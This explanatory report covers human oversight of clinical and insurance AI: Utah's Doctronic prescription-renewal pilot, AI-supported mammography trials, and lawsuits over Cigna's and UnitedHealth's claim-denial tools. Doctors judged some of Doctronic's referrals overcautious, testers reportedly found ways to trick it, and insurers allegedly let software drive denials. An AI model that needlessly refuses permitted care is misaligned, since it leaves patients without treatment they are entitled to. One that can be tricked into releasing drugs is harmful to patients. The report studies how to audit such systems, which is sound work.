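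2. The AI compares the prescription with Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new symptoms, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.
4. The AI renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI should refer a case to a doctor if the case is complex, falls outside the AI's guidelines or contains conflicting information, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to a doctor. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a normally eligible drug but was refused and transferred to a video consultation.

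The main weakness is that the AI works from incomplete information. A dispensing record shows that a patient collected her tablets, but it may not show that her kidneys have got worse or that a hospital told her to stop taking them. The state argues that many ordinary renewals rest on no more information than this. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give an emergency refill from their own records. But the memorandum accepts that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, while leaving them free to decline both.

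### Who is liable

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running and monitoring the system, and harmed patients can still sue the company. The state won't enforce its licensing rules against the AI's renewals or discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on one. In the later stages, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had never read it.

Doctronic's terms of service said that nobody could hold the company liable for medical malpractice, and they capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance, according to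 its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

### 250 patients in total

At launch, Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the same figure. The signed agreement requires much less:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
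| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to doctors |

The 250 figure counts patients across all the drugs combined. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the number as the first 250 patients. The company's account of stage two in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* differs again: doctors check only 10% of cases. The agreement is the better authority unless the state has amended it.

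The list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so 250 reviews per class would have meant 2,250 in total. With 250 patients across all classes, each class averages about 28 reviews, and 28 reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. Some classes will get far fewer. For example, only five of the 192 drugs are for preventing blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the 250 would be taking one of these five, and seven reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 35%.

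Ending case-by-case review separately for each drug class would avoid this. Blood pressure tablets might reach 250 reviews within weeks and blood thinners only after a year, and doctors would keep approving every blood thinner renewal until then. The state could also require more reviews for drugs where an error does more harm. It might require 250 for allergy tablets and 3,000 for blood thinners, and never end review for some drugs.

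The May memorandum takes a step towards this by treating riskier drugs differently. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. For three drugs that prevent clots, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and pass any "yes" answer to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Sampling would probably not have led to these changes, because a flecainide renewal could follow every rule and still be unwise. The changes depended on someone questioning the list of drugs, which clinical experts had already reviewed before launch.

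### What 250 correct renewals would show

If doctors review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no serious errors, the serious error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three, or up to 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. The last column below assumes that reviewers notice only a third of the errors, as doctors did in the simulation with AI-drafted replies, though reviewers of renewals may do better or worse.

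| Reviews with no serious error found | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals, if reviewers notice all of them | If reviewers notice a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (end of stage one) | up to 120 | up to 360 |
| 1,250 (end of stage two) | up to 24 | up to 72 |

Stage two gives a much better estimate, but 1,000 patients may receive their drugs before anyone reviews the prescriptions. A quick review reduces the risk, because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can phone a patient who has taken only one of 90 tablets. The state requires only that the review come "soon after" the prescription.

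In stage three, sampling will miss many rare errors. If 10,000 renewals include ten serious errors, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance.

Reviews of ordinary requests also provide little evidence of how the system handles people who try to trick it, for instance to obtain drugs they shouldn't have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers looked for ways to trick the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard limits block controlled substances.

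### How often the AI and doctors agree

Before launch, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data helped persuade Utah.

The study is weak evidence about renewals. The company's two founders were among its authors, and it covered urgent care, where a doctor decides how to treat a new complaint such as a sore throat. A renewal depends instead on noticing that a familiar drug no longer suits the patient. The standard for a match also seems generous, since in at least 18% of cases the treatment plans matched but the diagnoses did not.

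The state published results for the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Converted to 1,000 requests, the percentages are roughly:

| Out of every 1,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
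| Doctor agreed with passing it on | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

Doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals at first, and with 97% after the second opinion. The remaining 3% would be about 300 in every 10,000 recommended renewals. Few of these would necessarily be dangerous. In its first reports, the company rated the disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. But in stage three, most such renewals would go to the pharmacy without a doctor asking for the missing blood test.

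The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the rate but not lower it. For a fair estimate, the second doctor should also review a random sample of the renewals that the first accepted, without knowing the first doctor's decision on any case.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent operation, the doctor might not have known about it either and so agreed with the AI's mistake. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to its slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the doctors or the AI are right. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, likewise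 argues that agreement rates alone can't establish safety.

### Why rare harms need follow-up of patients

A doctor reviewing a renewal can judge whether the AI asked sensible questions but cannot see what happens to the patient later. If a blood thinner causes a bleed six weeks after the renewal, the patient will probably go to an emergency department where the staff know nothing about the pilot, and the renewal could still look faultless in the monthly sample.

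The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm of which it "becomes aware". About three months after launch, the state said on its web page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. The lack of reports is reassuring only if someone would have connected any harm to the renewal and reported it.

Active follow-up would mean contacting every patient, perhaps after 30 and 90 days, to ask about hospital visits and new diagnoses. With patients' consent, researchers could also check hospital records. The follow-up should include patients whom the AI passed to a doctor, because going without a drug can also be dangerous. The memorandum cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

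Follow-up also needs a comparison group, because some people on blood thinners will bleed even when a doctor renews their prescriptions carefully. Suppose, hypothetically, that 0.5% of patients have a serious bleed within 90 days when a doctor decides on the renewal, and 0.75% when the AI does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 16,000 patients in each group. The pilot is unlikely to reach that many patients on blood thinners for a long time, so someone also has to investigate each serious event and consider whether asking another question or ordering a blood test would have prevented it.

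### What would halt the pilot

Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a corrective plan, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The state can also modify or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

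The agreement names the benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no failing thresholds. Officials would have to decide after seeing the results whether, for example, two serious errors in 250 patients were too many.

A numerical rule is not hard to write. For example, the state could pause the pilot if doctors found four serious errors among the 1,000 patients in stage two. With one renewal each and reviewers who notice every serious error, the rule would work as follows:

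| True rate of serious errors | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 74% |
| 1% | 99% |

A death that the AI could have prevented might justify a pause by itself. The rule should also specify which changes to the system restart the count. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found some of its referrals too cautious. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one passed to a doctor, so the earlier reviews would not show how well it handles them. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, similarly warns that suppliers may be able to change a tool significantly after it is adopted, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

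### The dispute and the pilot's status in late 2026

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot, because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That answer is reasonable for stage one but will no longer apply once stage two begins. The state also said that clinicians had reviewed the plan before launch, but Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board of AI specialists overseeing the pilot has no doctors.

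The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, so federal regulators are unlikely to settle the matter soon.

Doctronic's founders had thought tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Seven months after launch, it was still in stage one. The original 12-month term ended in October, and on 4 November HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the program but dropped two drugs from its list. It is unclear whether the state has formally extended the agreement or allowed the pilot to enter stage two.

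Utah has tightened the terms for newer pilots. In October, it announced a second renewal service, August AI. The service will have an outside evaluator and start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that doctors will again begin by reviewing each refill before the patient receives it. August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces that oversight.

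Another company, Nolla Health, has an AI that prescribes eight acne creams and gels. Doctors will check prescriptions for its first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly reviews, then at least 10% each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Before sampling begins, Nolla's doctors will have checked prescriptions for about 62 patients per product, and most of the products carry little risk beyond skin irritation. Doctronic's doctors will have checked prescriptions for six or seven patients per drug, on a list that includes blood thinners.

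## Breast screening: one reader or two, according to risk

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Researchers in Sweden tested whether an AI risk score could identify the scans that need only one reader. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 women and followed them for two years, so their trial provides evidence about later harm, which Utah's prescription pilot lacks.

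### What the second reader adds

The two radiologists read each scan independently. In Germany, if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most recalls are false alarms. In a large German study described below, radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in six.

Even two readers miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Double reading also means that radiologists, who are in short supply, spend a lot of time on scans with nothing to find.

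### How the Swedish trial divided the scans

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10:

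- One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10.
- The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but they were instructed to turn the marks on only after reading the scan themselves.

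Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. A radiologist may look harder at a scan scored as high-risk and be less inclined to recall a healthy woman whose scan is scored as low-risk. Someone measuring a system's errors, as in document disclosure, should work without seeing its verdict, but these radiologists were deciding whether to recall each woman.

The readers recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans the software had flagged as the riskiest, rejecting about 400 of its strongest warnings.

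### The results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
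|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. The number of readings fell by 44%. It could have fallen by at most 50%, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

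The MASAI trial tested several measures together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The scores and marks may have helped find the extra cancers much more than the change in the number of readers did. A clinic that hid the marks and used the software only to decide which scans get a second reader would be using a method that the trial did not test.

### Why interval cancers are the test

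Further tests reveal a false alarm within weeks. But when a cancer is missed, the woman receives a normal result, and nobody learns of the mistake until she develops symptoms or has her next scan.

When a programme removes a reader, counting the cancers found at screening is not enough. The new method could find more slow-growing cancers while missing some of the fast-growing ones that the second reader used to catch. Counting interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, would reveal that loss. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that interval cancers tend to be more aggressive.

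MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. With standard reading, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the AI method could pass only if the results ruled out a rate above about 2.11.

The observed rate was 1.55 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the upper figure would mean about 32 extra cases per 100,000 women. Reports of "12% fewer" interval cancers give the best estimate, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

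The 20% margin is also less strict than it sounds, because even perfect reading would not prevent most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers under standard reading would have been visible on the earlier scan. An 18% rise in the total, caused entirely by poorer reading, would mean 17 more visible cancers missed, an increase of nearly 60%. The Swiss sample is small, and signs are easier to see in hindsight, so this is only a rough guide to how much reading could worsen within the 20% margin.

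### PRAIM: a larger study without random assignment

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, more than four times as many women as MASAI. Its 119 radiologists used mammography machines from five manufacturers.

Two radiologists read every scan in both groups. The AI, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57% of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

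After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing. Some used the AI viewer for the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The group without AI therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious scans.

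| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Without adjustment, the gain in detection is only about 8%, and AI appears to increase recalls by 16%. For the adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. In one of several checks on the method, they looked for an effect where none should exist and found a difference of 0.8%, but the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

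Random assignment would have avoided this problem, as it did in MASAI. PRAIM is still useful evidence that the gain is not confined to one Swedish region or one supplier. But it had no data on interval cancers when it was published, and it did not test the effect of removing a reader.

### Removing the reader altogether

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than under standard reading, and recalls 15% lower. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 scans tagged normal.

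That figure may be too low. Radiologists in the group without AI found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had tagged normal, about one in 4,300, compared with about one in 7,700 in the AI group. At the higher rate, the AI group would have had about 36 such cancers. The difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their scans. It could also mean that the tag made them less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert.

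*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial of this approach in 31,301 women. The software labelled low-risk scans normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every scan also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same women. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the AI method reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but it increased recalls by 14.8% and failed the non-inferiority test on that measure.

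A programme can also have one radiologist read every scan and use AI in place of the second. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, this method found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% interval 0% to 9%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. A much larger UK trial of the method is now enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

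### ChestLink: X-ray reports without a radiologist

European clinics can already use a system that reports some chest X-rays without a human reader. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, checks for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it finds none, it writes the report; otherwise, it sends the image to a radiologist, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. It launched in 2022 with a CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in the EU. It is certified in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

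Before a clinic starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the clinic's old X-rays, sometimes two years' worth, along with the radiologists' reports. This lets the company estimate how many normal images the software can report by itself, typically 15% to 40% of the daily total. Once the clinic is using it, the software produces daily summaries of the reports it has written, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. These summaries can show that the number of automatic reports has suddenly doubled, but they can't show which reports are wrong.

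The approval covers reports that no radiologist has seen, so a clinic that wants a routine second check must organise it itself. The published accuracy figures can help it estimate how large that check must be. Oxipit (2022) describes a Finnish preprint on 10,000 X-rays in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, meaning that it flagged nearly all the abnormal images and recognised about a third of the normal ones as normal.

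Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal. At those rates, ChestLink would write about 2,550 reports and wrongly call six abnormal images normal. If a radiologist reread a random 300 of the reports, there would be about a 50% chance of finding none of the six errors. If sensitivity fell to 99%, the software would make 30 such errors, and the sample would contain three or four of them on average.

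Chest X-rays also have no scheduled next round, so the clinic would have no ready-made equivalent of the interval cancer count. It would have to link automatic reports to patients' later diagnoses, for example by looking for lung cancers diagnosed within a year of a "normal" report.

### Would the Swedish results hold elsewhere?

MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country. Most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 scans a year. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, says these features could limit how far the results apply elsewhere (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, Science Media Centre Spain, 2026). The head of an Indian radiology AI company makes a similar point about India, where equipment and image quality vary widely (*AI-supported mammography more effective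 than standard screening*, Telegraph India).

The German and Spanish studies answer part of this objection, as does a Korean study of a single-reading programme, where detection rose by 13.8%. But the methods differed so much that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using its own pooled estimate. None of these studies shows that an inexperienced radiologist can safely read alone. A new reader benefits more than an experienced one from a colleague who can catch her mistakes, so a clinic has good reason to keep double reading at first for the scans she reads.

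### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, who may then have surgery or radiotherapy she doesn't need. The MASAI results don't rule out overdiagnosis. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more in total after two years, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number.

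Some of those 65 may be due to chance. The others are probably a mixture of cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening and cancers that would never have caused harm. The improvement in sensitivity doesn't show how many there were of each, because both kinds count as successes. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%.

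Hernström and colleagues reply that most of the extra cancers were worth finding early. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into nearby tissue. The AI group did not have more low-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become invasive. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also thinks the pattern suggests real benefit. This is reasonable evidence, but among the invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100. In PRAIM, in situ cancers made up more than half of the adjusted increase.

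Later screening rounds should help settle this. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next rounds and the gap of 65 should shrink. If the gap remains, many of the extra cancers were probably overdiagnosed.

### Could radiologists lose their skill?

Radiologists may also get worse at reading without AI. If a programme keeps the same staff and cuts readings by 44%, a radiologist who used to read 5,000 scans a year will read about 2,800. She may come to rely on the AI's marks. MASAI and PRAIM compared reading with and without AI, but that comparison doesn't show whether a radiologist's unaided reading declines over several years.

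The concern matters in practice because the software sometimes fails. A clinic could have each radiologist read the same kind of test set every year without AI, using old scans with known outcomes. The set should include many cancers, since 200 ordinary scans would contain about one.

### What a clinic must monitor

Good trial results don't guarantee that the software will work in a particular clinic. In the GEMINI study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, the AI never received the images of 29.1% of the women, because an old IT fault ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also reports that the software didn't read a further 10.4% of examinations because they met its exclusion criteria.

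In MASAI, two radiologists read the scans that the AI failed to process. This is a safe default, but a clinic needs enough staff for it. If a clinic divided scans as MASAI did, losing the AI score for 29% of women would increase the number of initial readings by about a quarter.

Risk scores can also shift. The supplier had set Transpara's scale so that about 10% of scans would get each score, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10. Software updates can change the scores too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI system on Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, so an update can help with the cancers radiologists already find without helping with those they miss.

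When the AI is updated, a clinic can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans before using the new one. The test set should include earlier scans of women who later had interval cancers, because a set with only the cancers radiologists found would leave out the hardest ones. The clinic should also compare how many healthy women's scans each version gives the top score, since these scans determine much of the second readers' workload. If the scores have shifted, the clinic needs to set the threshold again.

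A new scanner is harder to test because the clinic can't X-ray the same women again just to compare machines. At first, the clinic could have two radiologists read every scan from the new machine and compare the scores with those of similar women scanned on the old one. Even a scanner from the same manufacturer may process images differently.

The following estimates are for a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year, with rates similar to MASAI's:

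| What to track | What it can reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Scans without a score | A broken connection or new exclusions | Within days |
| Share of scans scoring 10 | A shift in the scores, for example from 7% to 10% | About three weeks |
| Recall rate | A change in readers' decisions, for example from 2% to 3% | About three months |
| Cancers found at screening, by score | A large fall in detection, or cancers with unexpectedly low scores | A year or more |
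| Interval cancers | Cancers that screening missed | Two years or more |

The number of interval cancers is the most important measure and the slowest to obtain. The clinic would expect only 30 to 35 from each year's screening, and chance alone could make that number a third higher or lower. Because one clinic could not reliably detect a 20% rise, clinics using the same software need to pool their results and record the software version and scanner used for each score.

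Rereading a random sample of the single-read scans would find few missed cancers. If about 31% of interval cancers are visible on the earlier scan, 1,000 of these scans would contain roughly one missed cancer at most. A clinic would learn more by planting old scans of known cancers in the worklist, as banks do with test names.

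## Refused insurance claims and credit: when the law requires a person

A breast-screening programme can use trial results to decide whether it still needs a second reader, but a US health insurer often must have a doctor decide whether to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, because state law, Medicare rules or its own policy documents require it. European data protection law gives some protection to people refused credit by a computer. These rules specify who must decide, but are much less specific about how carefully that person must review the case.

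### Cigna's PxDx: 300,000 refusals in two months

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the US insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Its PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) lists the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. If a claim's diagnosis doesn't match, the system marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign.

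According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors didn't open patients' files.

Cigna disputes this and calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case. It says medical directors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

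The number of refusals is harder to explain than the timing. One medical director's scorecard listed 121,000 refusals in two months, or about 3,000 per working day. If the scorecard is right, she had less than ten seconds for each, even doing nothing else all day. The reporters couldn't establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the figures don't give a refusal rate.

PxDx made it cheaper for Cigna to refuse claims. In an ordinary refusal, a nurse and then a doctor review the claim, which can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than an ordinary review can cost. Without PxDx, Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test automatically.

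One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. On 31 March 2025 the judge rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He ruled only on whether the case could continue, not on whether the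 doctors had merely pushed a button. He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million Cigna members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Both sides proposed a timetable in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) under which they would exchange arguments on this request until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

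### UnitedHealth's nH Predict: allegations and findings

The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay by comparing her with a database of about six million others. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article by a critic of the industry, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

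An estimate like this can be accurate and still be a bad reason to stop paying. If a tool correctly predicts the median stay for patients like Lokken, half of them will need longer, and an insurer that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut those patients off too early.

Whether UnitedHealth used the tool that way is the central dispute. Much of what people repeat about the case is still allegation:

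| Statement | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors in refusing care | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it; no court has decided |
| About 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal, but only 0.2% of patients appealed | The plaintiffs | Allegation |
| Managers aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days | STAT, a health news site, citing internal documents | Press report |
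| The refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | A US Senate investigation | Cited by the court; doesn't show that the tool caused the rise |

A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats STAT's report about the 1% target. If the target existed, it would matter even if a doctor signed every refusal, because staff who must stay close to a prediction have little freedom to disagree with it.

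In February 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's internal AI review board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

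The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a human review that they didn't get. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that this defence comes too late, in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2025, a judge allowed part of a similar lawsuit over nH Predict to proceed against Humana, another insurer, according to BenefitsPRO (2025).

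### What US rules require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law does not prohibit software from approving care.

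California's law also requires the software to use information about the individual patient, not just data about a group. Insurers must periodically review how the software performs and let the state inspect it. So California requires both individual review of refusals and some quality monitoring, although it sets neither a minimum time per case nor a sample size. The law covers reviews after treatment as well as before. It doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

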